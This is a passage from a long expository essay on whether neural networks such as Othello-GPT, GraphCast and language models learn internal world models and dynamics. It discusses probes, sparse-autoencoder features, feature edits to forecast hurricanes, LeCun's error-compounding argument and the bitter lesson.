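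The researchers repeated the test with 1,000 boards that no legal game could produce, and the average fell to 0.06 errors. The training games contained no such boards, so the network must have been applying something general to its representation of the position. This could be a single rule or a bag of heuristics that each read a few squares, since either would work on an impossible board.

### "Mine" and "yours"

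The linear probes had failed because they were looking for the wrong quantity, as Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, discovered. Othello-GPT records whether a disc belongs to the player whose turn it is. Let $p$ be $+1$ when Black is to move and $-1$ when White is, and let $m$ be $+1$ for a disc that belongs to the player to move and $-1$ for an opponent's disc. The disc is then black if

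$$p\,m = +1$$

and white if $pm = -1$. No weighted sum of $p$ and $m$ can reproduce this product, so a linear probe cannot recover the color from them. When Nanda and colleagues asked for "mine", "yours" or "empty" instead, a linear probe read 99.6% of the squares correctly in the best layer. The best linear probe for color managed 75%.

This made editing much simpler. They turned an opponent's disc into one of the player's own by adding a fixed list of numbers to $x$ in each layer. These edits averaged 0.10 errors, about the same as with the earlier method. They could also erase a disc, with an average of 0.02 errors.

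A failed probe is therefore weak evidence that a network lacks some piece of information. A search for wind or pressure inside an emulator could likewise fail because the emulator represents the atmosphere in other terms, as the particle hypothesis suggests.

Nanda and colleagues also found that, from about the middle of the game onward, the network sometimes computes the legal moves before the full board, and does so more often toward the end. For each position, they compared the earliest layer from which a probe could read all 64 squares with the earliest layer from which the network's own output stage produced all the legal moves. They suggest that shortcuts become possible once most squares are full. But editing the network's internal board still changed the moves correctly late in the game, so the network seems to use both the board and the shortcuts.

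In 2025 Yuan and Søgaard re-examined the Othello results because they distrusted probes, which can pick up accidental correlations and reveal little about how a network arranges information overall. They instead compared pairs of networks by giving both the same games and fitting a linear map from one network's activity to the other's. After mapping, the similarity ranged from 69% to 97%, which they take as strong evidence that the networks had learned the same board.

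One weakness of this conclusion is that the compared networks were trained on only 20,000 games and still made many mistakes. On random games, the highest similarity score, 97%, was between BART and Mistral, which chose illegal moves 32% and 34% of the time. Two networks can evidently represent the games in similar ways even if neither has an accurate board. The edits in the earlier experiments remain the better evidence. Also in 2025, Vafa and colleagues found that such networks often recover only "enough of" the board, so we should not assume that the board they represent is complete.

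### Features inside GraphCast

A probe can find only what a researcher thinks to look for. A sparse autoencoder needs no such list. It tries to rewrite a network's internal activity as a sum of a few recurring patterns, chosen from a large dictionary that it learns from the activity itself. For GraphCast, let $\mathbf v$ be the 512 numbers that the network holds at one point of its mesh. The autoencoder looks for an approximation

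$$\mathbf v \approx \mathbf b + \sum_{j=1}^{4096} \alpha_j \mathbf w_j,$$

where $\mathbf b$ is a constant, each $\mathbf w_j$ is a pattern of 512 numbers, and no more than 32 of the strengths $\alpha_j$ differ from zero. Each pattern is called a feature. The hope is that features will be easier to interpret than the original numbers, which often respond to several unrelated things.

In *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model*, MacMillan and Ouellette trained autoencoders on the activity in GraphCast's eighth layer, halfway through its processor, over 40 years of ERA5 weather. They then compared each feature with maps on which people had marked tropical cyclones. They scored the match with the F1 score,

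$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R},$$

where $P$ is the share of flagged points that really lie in a cyclone and $R$ is the share of cyclone points that the feature flags. The best of the 4,096 features scored 0.48, while the best of the 512 original numbers scored 0.01. A score of 0.48 is far from perfect, but only about one mesh point in 10,000 lay in a cyclone, so chance would produce a score close to zero. The feature also followed individual storms, including Hurricane Ida in 2021.

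The method worked less well for other kinds of weather. For atmospheric rivers, which are long bands of moist air, one of the original numbers already scored 0.30, and most of the autoencoders did only somewhat better. No feature scored above 0.1 for atmospheric blocking, in which a stationary pressure pattern obstructs the usual flow of weather. GraphCast may represent blocking through many features at once, or in a form that a single map of active points cannot capture.

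Two features rose and fell over the year with the extent of Arctic and Antarctic sea ice, even though GraphCast receives no data on sea ice. MacMillan and Ouellette suggest that the network infers the extent of the ice from other variables, but note that they have shown only a correlation. GraphCast's inputs include the time of year, and any feature with the right seasonal cycle would track the average growth and melting of the ice. A better test would be whether the features also follow the ice in years when there is unusually little of it.

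The researchers also trained an autoencoder on a copy of GraphCast with random parameters. Its features also had daily and seasonal cycles, so these cycles alone are not evidence of learning. Most of the untrained network's strongest features marked fixed regions of the globe, while the trained network's looked much more like weather patterns. The researchers made this comparison by eye, so it is better evidence for a general difference between the two networks than for any claim about a particular feature.

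### Are single neurons meaningful?

The score of 0.01 for the best "neuron" in GraphCast seems to conflict with recent claims about language models. Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) that a network's own neurons are understandable building blocks, which researchers can study without an autoencoder. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) attributes to him the view that about 90% of neurons have one main job, if positive and negative activity count separately. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), a study from Anthropic, found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of sampled cases.

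Much of the conflict disappears once we ask what each group means by a neuron. Goodfire's companion paper, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, defines neurons as the hidden units of a layer's multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small network inside each layer. MacMillan and Ouellette's neurons are the 512 numbers of the running state, to which every layer adds its correction. There is little reason for any one of those numbers to mean something by itself. Suppose that the next layer begins by computing $W\mathbf v$. If we rotate the state by a matrix $R$ and adjust the weights to match, the result is unchanged:

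$$(WR^{-1})(R\mathbf v) = W\mathbf v.$$

The rotated network makes the same forecasts, but each of its 512 numbers is a mixture of the old ones. This argument is only approximate for real networks, because they include rescaling steps. It does not apply to the hidden units of an MLP, because each unit passes separately through a non-linear function. GraphCast also contains MLPs, but MacMillan and Ouellette did not test the hidden units of those MLPs.

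GraphCast and language models may differ in how they represent information from layer to layer. Beylich and colleagues tracked individual numbers in GraphCast's running state and found that the weather pattern in a given number could change abruptly between layers. A fitted linear map removed most of these changes, which suggests that the layers express similar information in different coordinates. Shone and Dunlap report that in language models, a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers. The two groups used different tests, so the contrast is only suggestive.

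The claims about language models are also disputed. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) supports them by showing that MLP neurons describe a model's activity as sparsely as autoencoder features do. But inneratom-ai measured how many neurons 23 open models needed on each token to keep their predictions almost unchanged. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 38% in the smallest model to 22% in the largest, while the number of neurons rose about twentyfold. Even if each neuron has a clear function, a researcher would have to follow very many of them to explain one prediction. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarizes an article in *MIT Technology Review*, Chris Potts of Stanford University regards Cammarata's essay as little more than a hunch.

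### Strengthening a hurricane from inside

A feature can match the weather even if GraphCast does not use it, so MacMillan and Ouellette tested the cyclone feature by changing its strength by a fixed percentage at every step of a ten-day forecast of Hurricane Ida. They left the rest of the network's activity alone, including the part that the autoencoder could not reconstruct.

Strengthening the feature made the forecast storm progressively stronger, and weakening the feature weakened the storm. With changes of up to 10% in either direction, or a cut of 50%, the storm still followed roughly the same path and died out over land. An increase of 50% produced a physically impossible runaway storm. Other cyclones responded in the same way.

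The altered storms also remained physically consistent over most of this range. Their air motions nearly conserved mass, and the heights of their pressure surfaces fitted the temperatures. With moderate changes, the wind around the eye still matched the pressure gradient. The FourCastNet forecasts in the withheld-storm experiments failed to keep this balance. The feature might encode a coherent storm, or, as MacMillan and Ouellette suggest is possible, later layers might repair an incoherent one. In either case, GraphCast must have learned how a cyclone's wind and pressure are related, though not necessarily why storms intensify.

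### A feature without physical meaning

Some of GraphCast's features are tied more to its mesh than to the weather. Gu and Last (2026), in *Auditing Learned Dynamics in Weather Models*, identified them by rotating the input around the globe, so that each weather system appeared at a different longitude. Most features moved with the weather, but six stayed at the same points of the mesh in all five rotations.

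When Gu and Last removed one of the six, the 48-hour forecast error for the height of the 500 hPa surface rose by 1.5 m, or 19%. Removing a feature that marked land and covered a similar area had almost no effect. Many of the other mesh features mattered much less, especially those that covered small areas.

This result shows that a feature can be important to a forecast without representing anything in the atmosphere. But it is weak evidence against learned dynamics. Only some mesh points have long-range links, and the network may need to distinguish them from the rest. Physics-based models also store facts about their own grids, such as the area of each cell. Some of the extra error may also come from the act of removing the feature. If a feature is always active at the same points, the later layers were trained with it present, and removing it gives them activity unlike any in training.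 Replacing the feature with its average value would be a less disruptive test.

### Correcting storms that are too weak

Gu and Last also tried to use features to improve forecasts. They chose seven cyclones that had intensified rapidly, whose deepening GraphCast tends to underestimate. One of the features they altered was active where air was rising unusually fast, and they associated it with convection. Another was active where the low-level wind was rotating strongly, a property called vorticity. If $f$ is a feature's activity and $f_0$ its usual activity at that place and time of year without a storm, the edited activity is

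$$f' = f + (\alpha - 1)\max(f - f_0,\, 0).$$

Setting $\alpha$ to 0 removes the storm's contribution, and values above 1 amplify it. The researchers applied the edit within 1,500 km of the storm's starting position at every six-hour step.

Removing the storm's contribution to the convection feature reduced the forecast drop in central pressure by a median of 2.5 hPa, compared with 3.0 hPa for the vorticity feature. Removing control features, which were active equally often around the globe, made a difference of less than 0.1 hPa. This comparison is limited because inside the storms the controls were only about 2% as active as the group of convection features, so there was almost nothing to remove.

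Amplifying the convection feature cut the error in central pressure by a median of 51%, but only when Gu and Last chose the best $\alpha$ for each storm after seeing the result. For Typhoon Haishen, an $\alpha$ of 1.5 halved the error, while an $\alpha$ of 3 more than tripled it. A forecaster could not know the best value in advance, so Gu and Last also chose $\alpha$ for each storm using only the other six storms. They compared the results with a standard statistical correction, which adds the average error of the other six storms to the forecast pressure.

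| Median pressure error (hPa) | Strength tuned on the same storm | Strength set from the other storms |
|---|---|---|
| Convection feature | 2.4 | 7.4 |
| Vorticity feature | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Statistical correction | – | 2.3 |

The error without any change was 6.4 hPa, so the convection feature gave no benefit under the fairer test. The vorticity feature kept its full benefit but did no better than the simple correction. The task was easy for both, since all seven storms were of a kind that GraphCast tends to make too weak. The errors are also measured against ERA5, in which the lowest pressures of these storms were more than 40 hPa too high.

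The direction of the effects matters more than the size of the improvement for judging what GraphCast has learned. Rising air and rotation contribute to intensification, and editing the corresponding features changed the storms' intensity in the right direction. But the features were named from their correlations with ERA5 variables, and an edit that deepens a storm does not show that the feature represents convection itself. Doubling a group of three vorticity features also raised the activity of the separate cyclone feature by 65% during a forecast of Hurricane Ida. This may have happened because the forecast storm had become stronger and GraphCast received it as its next input, rather than because the features are linked inside the network.

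### Would another autoencoder find the same features?

All of these edits relied on one autoencoder. *Tropical Cyclone Attributes in Sparse Autoencoder Features of an AI Weather Model* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained five autoencoders on the same layer of GraphCast, each from a different random start, and compared them on 205 cyclones from 2018 and 2019. Every autoencoder had a feature that followed cyclones, but the best typical F1 score ranged from 0.35 to 0.51 across the five. The features also differed in what they responded to. In one autoencoder, a single feature followed cyclones far better than the rest, while in another the top two were nearly equal.

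GraphCast does contain information about cyclones, since all five autoencoders found it. But how that information divides into features depends partly on the autoencoder, so it is misleading to speak of *the* cyclone feature as if it were a single part of the network.

Liu and colleagues then trained autoencoders for all 16 layers and compared the leading cyclone feature in each with the storm's present position and its position six hours later. Up to layer 7, the feature generally matched the present position at least as well as the later one. From layer 8 onward it matched the later position better, and from layer 9 onward it also better matched the later pattern of pressure around the storm. GraphCast appears to move its representation of a cyclone forward in time across its layers.

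That is close to what the state-map condition requires of a network's internal activity, but the test covers only ordinary six-hour movements. GraphCast receives two successive weather states, so it could predict most storms' movements correctly by continuing their recent motion. A harder test would use storms that suddenly turn or intensify.

Beylich and colleagues found a similar gradual development in the winds. They decoded GraphCast, Aurora and ArchesWeather layer by layer and compared the part of the wind that fits geostrophic balance with the part that does not. At large scales, the winds were mostly close to balance from the earliest layers. At scales below about 1,000 km, the unbalanced share fell by about 30% on the way through the network. Balance is not an explicit part of the training, so the networks must have learned it from the data.

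### Do different models represent the world alike?

If several emulators had discovered the same description of the atmosphere, their internal activity should be similar even though their designs differ. Their numbers can't be compared directly, because each network has its own coordinates. Craig and colleagues instead ask whether two networks treat the same pairs of weather states as similar. Let $X_a$ be the first network's activity for state $a$ and $Y_a$ the second network's, both measured from their averages. The similarities within each network are

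$$K_{ab} = X_a \cdot X_b, \qquad L_{ab} = Y_a \cdot Y_b,$$

and the alignment of the two networks is

$$\frac{\sum_{a,b} K_{ab}L_{ab}}{\sqrt{\sum_{a,b} K_{ab}^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_{a,b} L_{ab}^2}}.$$

A value of 1 means that the networks agree on every pair, up to a constant factor. Craig and colleagues use a stricter version that counts only each state's ten nearest neighbors.

In preliminary results for single locations in January 2020, GraphCast and Aurora had an alignment of about 0.5 in the wintry middle latitudes and 0.8 in the tropics. Different versions of GraphCast had an alignment of about 0.95 with each other. For comparison, Craig and colleagues cite values of 0.06 to 0.22 between language and vision models, and 0.03 to 0.55 between most models of molecular structure. The alignment between emulators is part of their evidence that emulators share a description of the atmosphere.

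Shared data could explain much of the gap. GraphCast and Aurora were both trained on ERA5, receive nearly the same variables, and predict the same weather six hours later. If two weather maps look alike, any network that preserves most of its input will probably represent them similarly. A language model receives text and a vision model receives images, so each must discard much more of what is specific to its input before their representations can match. Their scores may be low because the test is harder for them, not because they represent the world less well.

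The higher alignment in the tropics is compatible with this explanation. Pressure and temperature there often vary more with the time of day than from one day to the next, and both emulators are told the time. They might agree mainly that one afternoon resembles another. Yuan and Søgaard's Othello networks are a further warning, because they trained on the same games and aligned closely while still making many illegal moves. (Their percentages are not comparable with Craig and colleagues' values, since they first fitted a map to bring the networks together.)

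Two comparisons would help separate the explanations. First, researchers could measure how well each emulator aligns with the raw ERA5 maps. If GraphCast and Aurora aligned much better with each other than with the maps, similar inputs could not be the whole reason. Second, researchers could compare both with an emulator trained on different data, such as ECMWF's GraphDOP, which learned directly from observations. Close alignment with GraphDOP would be harder to attribute to ERA5 and would make it more plausible that the emulators share a description of the atmosphere.

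## Does the build-up of errors show that a model lacks dynamics?

Most of the evidence from inside the networks concerns a single step, but in a long rollout one mistake can lead to others, and a well-known argument holds that language models are bound to fail for this reason. However, even a weather model with perfect equations soon diverges from the actual weather, so a failed long forecast may be weak evidence about what a model has learned.

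### LeCun's argument

The argument comes from the computer scientist Yann LeCun, who set it out in *Objective-Driven AI* (2024), a set of lecture slides. Picture every possible text as a path through a branching tree, with one branch for each token that could come next. The correct answers occupy a small part of the tree. If every new token has probability $e$ of leaving that part, an answer of $n$ tokens is correct with probability

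$$P(\text{correct}) = (1-e)^n.$$

With $e = 0.01$, this is 0.37 for 100 tokens and 0.00004 for 1,000. LeCun concludes that language models are "doomed" unless someone redesigns them. LeCun (2025) repeats the argument in *SSL, JEPA, World Models and the Future of AI* but adds the condition that errors are independent.

LeCun's proposed redesign plans with a learned world model, which predicts an abstract description of the next state. To plan several steps ahead, the system has to apply this model repeatedly to its own predictions, so errors could build up there too, though perhaps more slowly, because an abstract description leaves out unpredictable detail. One therefore cannot tell from the formula alone whether a system has a world model.

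### Can a model recover?

The formula follows from its assumptions, so the dispute is about whether they hold. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, lists three: the error rate is constant, errors are independent, and the model never recovers from one. To see how much recovery matters, suppose that a model that has gone wrong gets back on track with probability $r$ at each token. The probability that it is on track after $n$ tokens is then

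$$P_n = \frac{r}{e+r} + \frac{e}{e+r}\,(1-e-r)^n.$$

With $e = 0.01$ and $r = 0.1$, this settles at 0.91 instead of falling toward zero. LeCun's formula gives a lower figure because it counts only text that never went wrong. That standard is too strict for a calculation in which the model corrects a slip before giving its answer. It is right for a finished proof, but an automatic checker can reject a bad step and let the model try again. Miranda proposes testing which formula better fits systems that use such a checker, but reports no results.

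Another objection, from a commenter on the LessWrong post *Contra LeCun on autoregressive LLMs are doomed*, is that text can depart from the patterns of its source and still be coherent and true. LeCun's tree already allows for many correct answers, so this objection is more about the size of $e$ than the form of his argument.

Errors may also matter at only a few points. In *Beyond Exponential Decay*, Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025) distinguish "key" tokens, such as factual claims and logical operators, from the majority, which are easy to predict from the surrounding text. They cite a measurement that about 9% of tokens in natural text depend strongly on distant context. If only those tokens could be wrong, each with a 1% chance, a text of 100 tokens would be right 91% of the time and a text of 1,000 tokens 40% of the time. With a fixed share of key tokens, accuracy therefore still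 declines exponentially, but more slowly. Arbuzov and colleagues avoid exponential decline by hypothesizing that the number of key tokens grows more slowly than the text, which they have not tested directly.

Errors could also build up faster than LeCun's formula implies. *Why Exposure Bias Matters* (2022) analyzes the mismatch between training, when a language model predicts from real text, and use, when it predicts from its own output. At best, the total error grows in proportion to the length of the text. At worst, it grows with the square of the length, because each mistake makes later ones more likely.

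### Experiments on long tasks

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) looked for this effect in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, using a task that requires almost no knowledge. They gave language models a list of five-letter words, each paired with a number from −99 to 99. At each turn a model received one word and had to add its number to a running total. Nearly all the models got the first turn right, but even the best of this group, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without a mistake.

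The models also became less accurate at single turns as the task went on. To find out why, the researchers rewrote the record of earlier turns to contain a chosen share of wrong totals. Even with a perfect record, the models were somewhat less accurate at turn 100 than at the start, and each increase in the share of errors lowered their accuracy further. The errors were therefore not independent and built up faster than a constant $e$ would predict. Larger models were just as prone to this effect of earlier errors. However, earlier errors did not affect models trained to reason at length before answering, and one of them, GPT-5, carried out more than 2,100 steps in a single turn.

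The rule for each step in this task is addition. The models could apply it almost perfectly at the first turn, but they still got the total wrong in later turns. A model can therefore handle each step well and still fail over many steps, so its failure does not show that it lacks the rule.

Results from more realistic tasks are harder to interpret. The evaluation group METR measures how an AI agent's success depends on the time a human would need for the task. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord suggested that agents fail at a constant rate per minute of human time, which is LeCun's formula with minutes in place of tokens. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) reports that Ord has since concluded that the risk of failure probably falls as a task goes on.

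Zhao shows that success rates for tasks of different lengths cannot support that conclusion either. Suppose an agent always succeeds at half of its tasks and has a 50% risk of failure in each hour of the others. It then succeeds at 75% of one-hour tasks and 62.5% of two-hour tasks. The risk seems to fall from 25% in the first hour to 17% in the second, although it is constant within each task.

Zhao also ran four experiments on two open reasoning models, asking them for either a certain number of steps or twice as many. The models did the same opening steps less accurately in the longer version. The biggest cause seemed to be the longer lists in the prompt. The probability of an error at a given step can therefore depend on the length of the whole task, which neither a constant $e$ nor a simple recovery rate allows for.

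### Language models as step-by-step simulators

Adding numbers tests whether a model can track one quantity, while Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models could simulate whole environments. They fine-tuned two small models on records of an agent acting in text-based worlds, training them to predict how the world would respond to an action. The better model predicted the exact next response 99.9% of the time in a simulated household and 79% of the time on a simulated shopping website.

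To test longer runs, the researchers had agents attempt tasks inside the simulation, then replayed the same actions in the real environment. They divided the success rate of the replayed actions by the agents' success rate when working directly in the real environment. The average ratio was 0.96 for the household and above 0.9 for two other rule-governed worlds, but 0.67 for the shopping site. A high ratio does not rule out errors in the simulation that did not affect the outcome of a task.

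The shopping simulation failed largely because the model had to invent search results, which it couldn't work out from general rules about how shops work. When the researchers supplied real search results at the start, the ratio for one agent, GPT-4o, rose from 0.56 to nearly 1. Most of that agent's failures therefore came from missing information about the state, so they are weak evidence that the model had learned the wrong law of change.

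Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *World Agent*, used small artificial worlds in which a program computes what happens next. They asked eight language models to predict every change and scored the predictions from 0 to 1. When the models had explicit rules but no feedback, the average score fell from 0.68 early in a run to 0.44 at the end. With only brief descriptions of the rules, it fell from 0.27 to 0.04. With the brief descriptions and the true outcome revealed after each step, it fell only slightly, from 0.43 to 0.39.

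Feedback in this test both corrected the models' picture of the current state and let them infer rules that the descriptions had left out, so the nearly flat score is only partly evidence about accumulating errors. The low starting score of 0.27 also shows that the models often lacked the rules before errors had time to build up. Most of the eight models were small and inexpensive, so stronger ones might do better.

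### How a perfect forecast goes wrong

Errors in a weather forecast grow even when the model's rules are exactly right. Suppose that the estimate of today's weather is wrong by 1% of the largest possible error, and that errors double every 1.5 days. After ten days the error would have doubled almost seven times and reached about 100%. In practice, growth slows near the maximum, so the forecast keeps some accuracy for a few more days. By LeCun's standard, a perfect model would also be doomed, because its forecasts always diverge from the actual weather.

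An emulator adds errors of its own. Let $\delta_0$ be the error in the starting state, $\varepsilon_k$ the error that the model adds at step $k$, and $a$ the factor by which the atmosphere multiplies an existing error during one step. While errors remain small, the error after $n$ steps is roughly

$$\delta_n = a^n\delta_0 + \sum_{k=0}^{n-1} a^{\,n-1-k}\,\varepsilon_k.$$

With six-hour steps and a doubling time of 1.5 days, $a$ is 1.12. A model that starts from a perfect estimate but adds a 0.1% error at every step would be wrong by 82% after ten days. If the system did not amplify errors, the same model would be wrong by 4%. The total error therefore depends as much on the system as on the model.

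Fang and Mengaldo (2026), in *Dynamics-Aware Weighting for Deep Learning Forecasts of Chaotic Systems*, derive a more general form of the sum, in which the amplification varies with the state. They also show that better training can reduce the model's share of the error. When they trained networks on simple chaotic systems, they gave extra weight to rare, complicated states. For a three-variable system devised by Lorenz, forecasts stayed correlated with the truth about 80% longer than with ordinary training, although the system was just as chaotic.

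The formula compares a forecast only with the true path, so it doesn't show whether the model has drifted into states that never occur. A forecast for next month can put every storm in the wrong place and still show realistic weather. A faulty model might instead produce an atmosphere that grows steadily colder or loses its storms. Both forecasts could have the same average error, but only the second is evidence against learned dynamics.

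### The missing butterfly effect

Researchers can also test an emulator by comparing how fast its errors grow with what theory predicts for a chaotic atmosphere. In 1969 Lorenz used a simplified model of turbulence to show that each halving of the initial error should extend a useful forecast by less than the one before. If errors of every size doubled in 1.5 days, each halving would add 1.5 days. But very small errors grow much faster than large ones and spread to larger scales, so even a nearly perfect starting estimate would allow only about two weeks of useful forecasts. Meteorologists call this the butterfly effect.

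Selz and Craig (2026), in *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, looked for the butterfly effect in six AI models and in ICON, a physics-based model from Germany. In a 2023 pilot study, they had found that Pangu-Weather lacked the effect. They ran five forecasts with each model from starting states that differed by only a thousandth of the uncertainty in present-day estimates of the weather, then measured how quickly the winds at jet-stream height diverged. To find out whether forecasting had a limit, they repeated the experiment with larger initial differences and ran it for 45 days.

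| | Growth in the first 12 hours | Where the differences grew | Apparent limit of useful forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICON | very fast | mostly where it rained | 12–13 days |
| Pangu-Weather, Aurora | slow | where ordinary forecast errors grow | none |
| GraphCast | fast | scattered, like noise | about 15 days |

In the most detailed version of ICON, the energy of the differences grew about 100,000-fold in 12 hours. In theory, tiny errors grow fastest in rain clouds, where condensing water vapor releases heat. A coarser version of ICON, whose forecasts were about as smooth as the emulators', behaved broadly the same way, so blurring alone does not explain why the emulators failed.

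GraphCast's result shows why Selz and Craig needed several tests. Numerical noise that slowly spread to larger weather systems produced its limit of about 15 days, which looks nearly right. FourCastNet and NeuralGCM produced similar noise on graphics processors, the chips on which AI models normally run. When the researchers ran these two models on ordinary processors, the rapid error growth vanished. Graphics processors calculate with less precision, and their rounding errors can exceed the tiny differences under study. GenCast also produced noise, but the researchers could run it only on graphics processors.

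Selz and Craig think the training data are the likely cause. Emulators learn from estimates of past weather, and the errors in those estimates are about a thousand times larger than the differences in the experiment. A network cannot learn from such data how the atmosphere would respond to a much smaller change. A network that minimizes its average error should give nearly the same forecast for two starting states that differ so little. The models' size and design made little difference, and even the hybrid NeuralGCM failed the test.

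This explanation is plausible but untested, because nobody retrained an emulator on data that contain the effect. All the forecasts also began on the same date in June 2021, and they were compared with a simulation, because nobody can rerun the real atmosphere from a slightly different start.

LeCun treats the growth of errors as the fault, but Pangu-Weather and Aurora fail this test because their errors grow too slowly. A program that copied the closest past case would have the same fault in an extreme form, because two nearly identical starting states would usually match the same past case and produce identical forecasts. However, the emulators did reproduce the slower growth of larger errors. From about the second day, all the AI and physics-based forecasts diverged at a similar rate. This is good evidence that the emulators have learned how large weather systems amplify errors. In everyday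 forecasting the initial errors are already large, and Selz and Craig see no sign that the missing butterfly effect harms these forecasts.

### Running for months or years

Some AI models also run far beyond the two-week limit without breaking down. Lehmann and colleagues ran Aurora and SFNO, a version of FourCastNet, for a year. NeuralGCM has completed 36-year simulations, though researchers supplied the sea surface temperatures. These help keep the simulated atmosphere realistic, much as the real search results did for the shopping site.

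To stay stable, a model has to correct its own drift. Suppose an emulator adds 0.01°C of false warming at every six-hour step. After a year, or 1,460 steps, the error would be 14.6°C. If the emulator also removed 1% of any excess warmth at each step, the error would level off at about 1°C. This correction acts like the recovery rate $r$ in the language example, where a small tendency to return to the right path keeps errors from accumulating without limit.

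Developers encourage this kind of correction in several ways. They can train a network on forecasts of many steps, which penalizes errors that grow later. GraphCast's training covered three days of consecutive forecasts and NeuralGCM's covered five. Pangu-Weather's developers trained it on single steps, but added a network that advances 24 hours at a time so that long forecasts need fewer steps. Another method is to add noise to the training inputs, which also kept the orbit network's long forecasts from drifting. Developers can also control how a model handles patterns of different sizes. NeuralGCM's training penalizes the loss of fine detail, and SFNO represents the weather as waves on a sphere, which suits the shape of the Earth better than a flat grid. These models differ in too many other ways for a comparison to show which method matters most.

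Some of these methods could make the dynamics less realistic. A network trained to filter out noise in its input should also filter out real disturbances of the same size, which would suppress the butterfly effect. An emulator might also stay stable because it pulls every state back toward the average climate of its training data, as two emulators seemed to do when they started from a warmer climate. A warmer planet radiates more heat to space, which limits the real atmosphere's temperature but would not return it to the climate of the 1990s.

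Stability alone is therefore weak evidence of learned dynamics, since a program that printed the average weather for each date would also stay stable indefinitely. Long-run statistics, such as how often storms form, how long heat waves last and how rainfall shifts during El Niño, are more informative. A model with the right dynamics should reproduce them even after its forecast no longer matches the actual weather. A model could also match past statistics by replaying or recombining old weather, so a match is not conclusive. The test is harder to pass if the climate has changed and the model's statistics are compared with those of a physics-based model.

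When a program defines the world a language model is simulating, researchers can run similar tests by making a small change to the starting state and checking whether the model's simulated histories diverge as fast as the program's. The CivWorldBench results suggest that language models may have the opposite fault to Pangu-Weather, because the language models changed their forecasts about as much after irrelevant edits as after real ones. For ordinary writing, nobody knows how quickly two almost identical conversations should diverge.

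## Did learning from data beat built-in physics?

Emulators now outscore physics-based models on most measures, although nobody programmed the equations of motion into them. Many AI researchers would see this as an example of "the bitter lesson", the computer scientist Richard Sutton's claim that, over the history of AI, general methods that exploit growing computing power have beaten methods built on human knowledge. But the emulators may have acquired much of their physics through their training data or their design. Language models raise a similar question, because they learn from text written by people who already knew a great deal about the world.

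### Sutton's claim

Sutton (2019) argues in *The Bitter Lesson* that general methods that can use more and more computation are ultimately the most effective, "by a large margin". Methods that build in human knowledge of a subject do well at first, but their progress levels off. As computation gets cheaper, larger-scale search or learning overtakes them. Sutton's examples are chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. The program that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on a massive search through possible moves instead of human ideas about strategy.

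Weather fits this pattern imperfectly. The chess program still contained the rules of chess, and the equations of motion are arguably more like rules than strategy. Physics-based models also become more accurate with more computation. Halving their horizontal grid spacing takes roughly eight times the computing power, according to Shipway, Bain and colleagues (2026) of Britain's Met Office in *Blending machine learning and physics-based approaches for weather and climate*. It is also unclear how much built-in knowledge the lesson allows. Sutton advises against building in even simple ideas about space and symmetry, yet he counts modern vision networks, whose design includes some of both, as a success for the lesson.

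If the lesson applies to weather, networks with little built-in knowledge will overtake models with a lot of it, and will keep improving as they grow. It would count against the lesson if networks stopped improving without help from physics, or if their success depended on physics in their data or design.

### How the gap closed

In 2020 physics-based models still had a large lead. Rasp and Thuerey (2020), in *Data-driven medium-range weather prediction with a Resnet pretrained on climate simulations*, trained a network on maps with grid points about 600 km apart. Its three-day forecasts of the height of the 500 hPa surface had a typical error of 27 m. A coarse version of ECMWF's physics-based model did equally well, but the operational version had an error of 16 m. Rasp and Thuerey judged that learning from data alone was unlikely to close this gap because there was too little training data.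 Larger networks did better, but as they grew, the gains shrank and overfitting increased.

GraphCast closed the gap within three years. It used almost the same years of ERA5, but its maps had about 500 times as many grid points as the earlier network's, and its training took about 900 chip-days instead of one. More detailed data and far more computation made up for the supposed shortage of past weather records, as one would expect from the bitter lesson. Computation doesn't explain all of the improvement, because GraphCast also had a different design and trained on several forecast steps in a row.

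Rasp and Thuerey had been most pessimistic about matching physics-based models at their full resolution of about 10 km. Rasp was later first author of the paper on WeatherNext 3, which forecasts surface conditions at that resolution more accurately than ECMWF's physics-based ensemble.

It is less clear whether accuracy has kept rising with scale. Rasp and colleagues made WeatherNext 3 wider and deeper than its predecessor, and its errors above the surface fell by roughly 5%. That extended useful forecasts by about six hours in little more than a year, while physics-based forecasting traditionally gained a day per decade. But they also added satellite images, finer grids and 20 more years of ERA5, so their results don't show how much size alone contributed. They suspect the larger network overfitted somewhat to tropical cyclones.

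Networks that learn only from ERA5 may be approaching a limit. In slides titled *AI-Direct Observation Prediction*, Boucher, Alexe and colleagues (2026) note that GraphCast, Pangu-Weather, AIFS and several others have about the same skill despite their different designs. *HealDA* (2026), a paper from Nvidia, notes that each advance in such models makes the next one harder. The slides also cite George Craig's estimate that better models could extend forecasts by one or two days, and better starting states by four or five. An emulator that takes its starting state from a physics-based system can gain only the one or two days from a better model. Rasp and Thuerey may have been right that a fixed set of training data limits skill, but wrong about where that limit lies.

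### Physics in the training data

Emulators inherit some physics from the model that filled the gaps in ERA5. Shipway and colleagues describe this as an indirect blend of data science and physics that people may overlook. According to an article in the ECMWF Newsletter, the 250 billion raw observations that ECMWF had by then prepared for training networks took up 2.5 terabytes, while ERA5 takes up more than 6,000 terabytes. The physics-based model presumably supplied much of the difference.

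One of Rasp and Thuerey's experiments shows how much a network can learn from a physics-based model. They trained one version only on 150 years of simulated climate. Its three-day error on ERA5 was 33 m, only slightly worse than the 32 m of a version trained on ERA5, and at five days their errors were equal. The network with the 27 m error was trained on the simulation first and then on ERA5.

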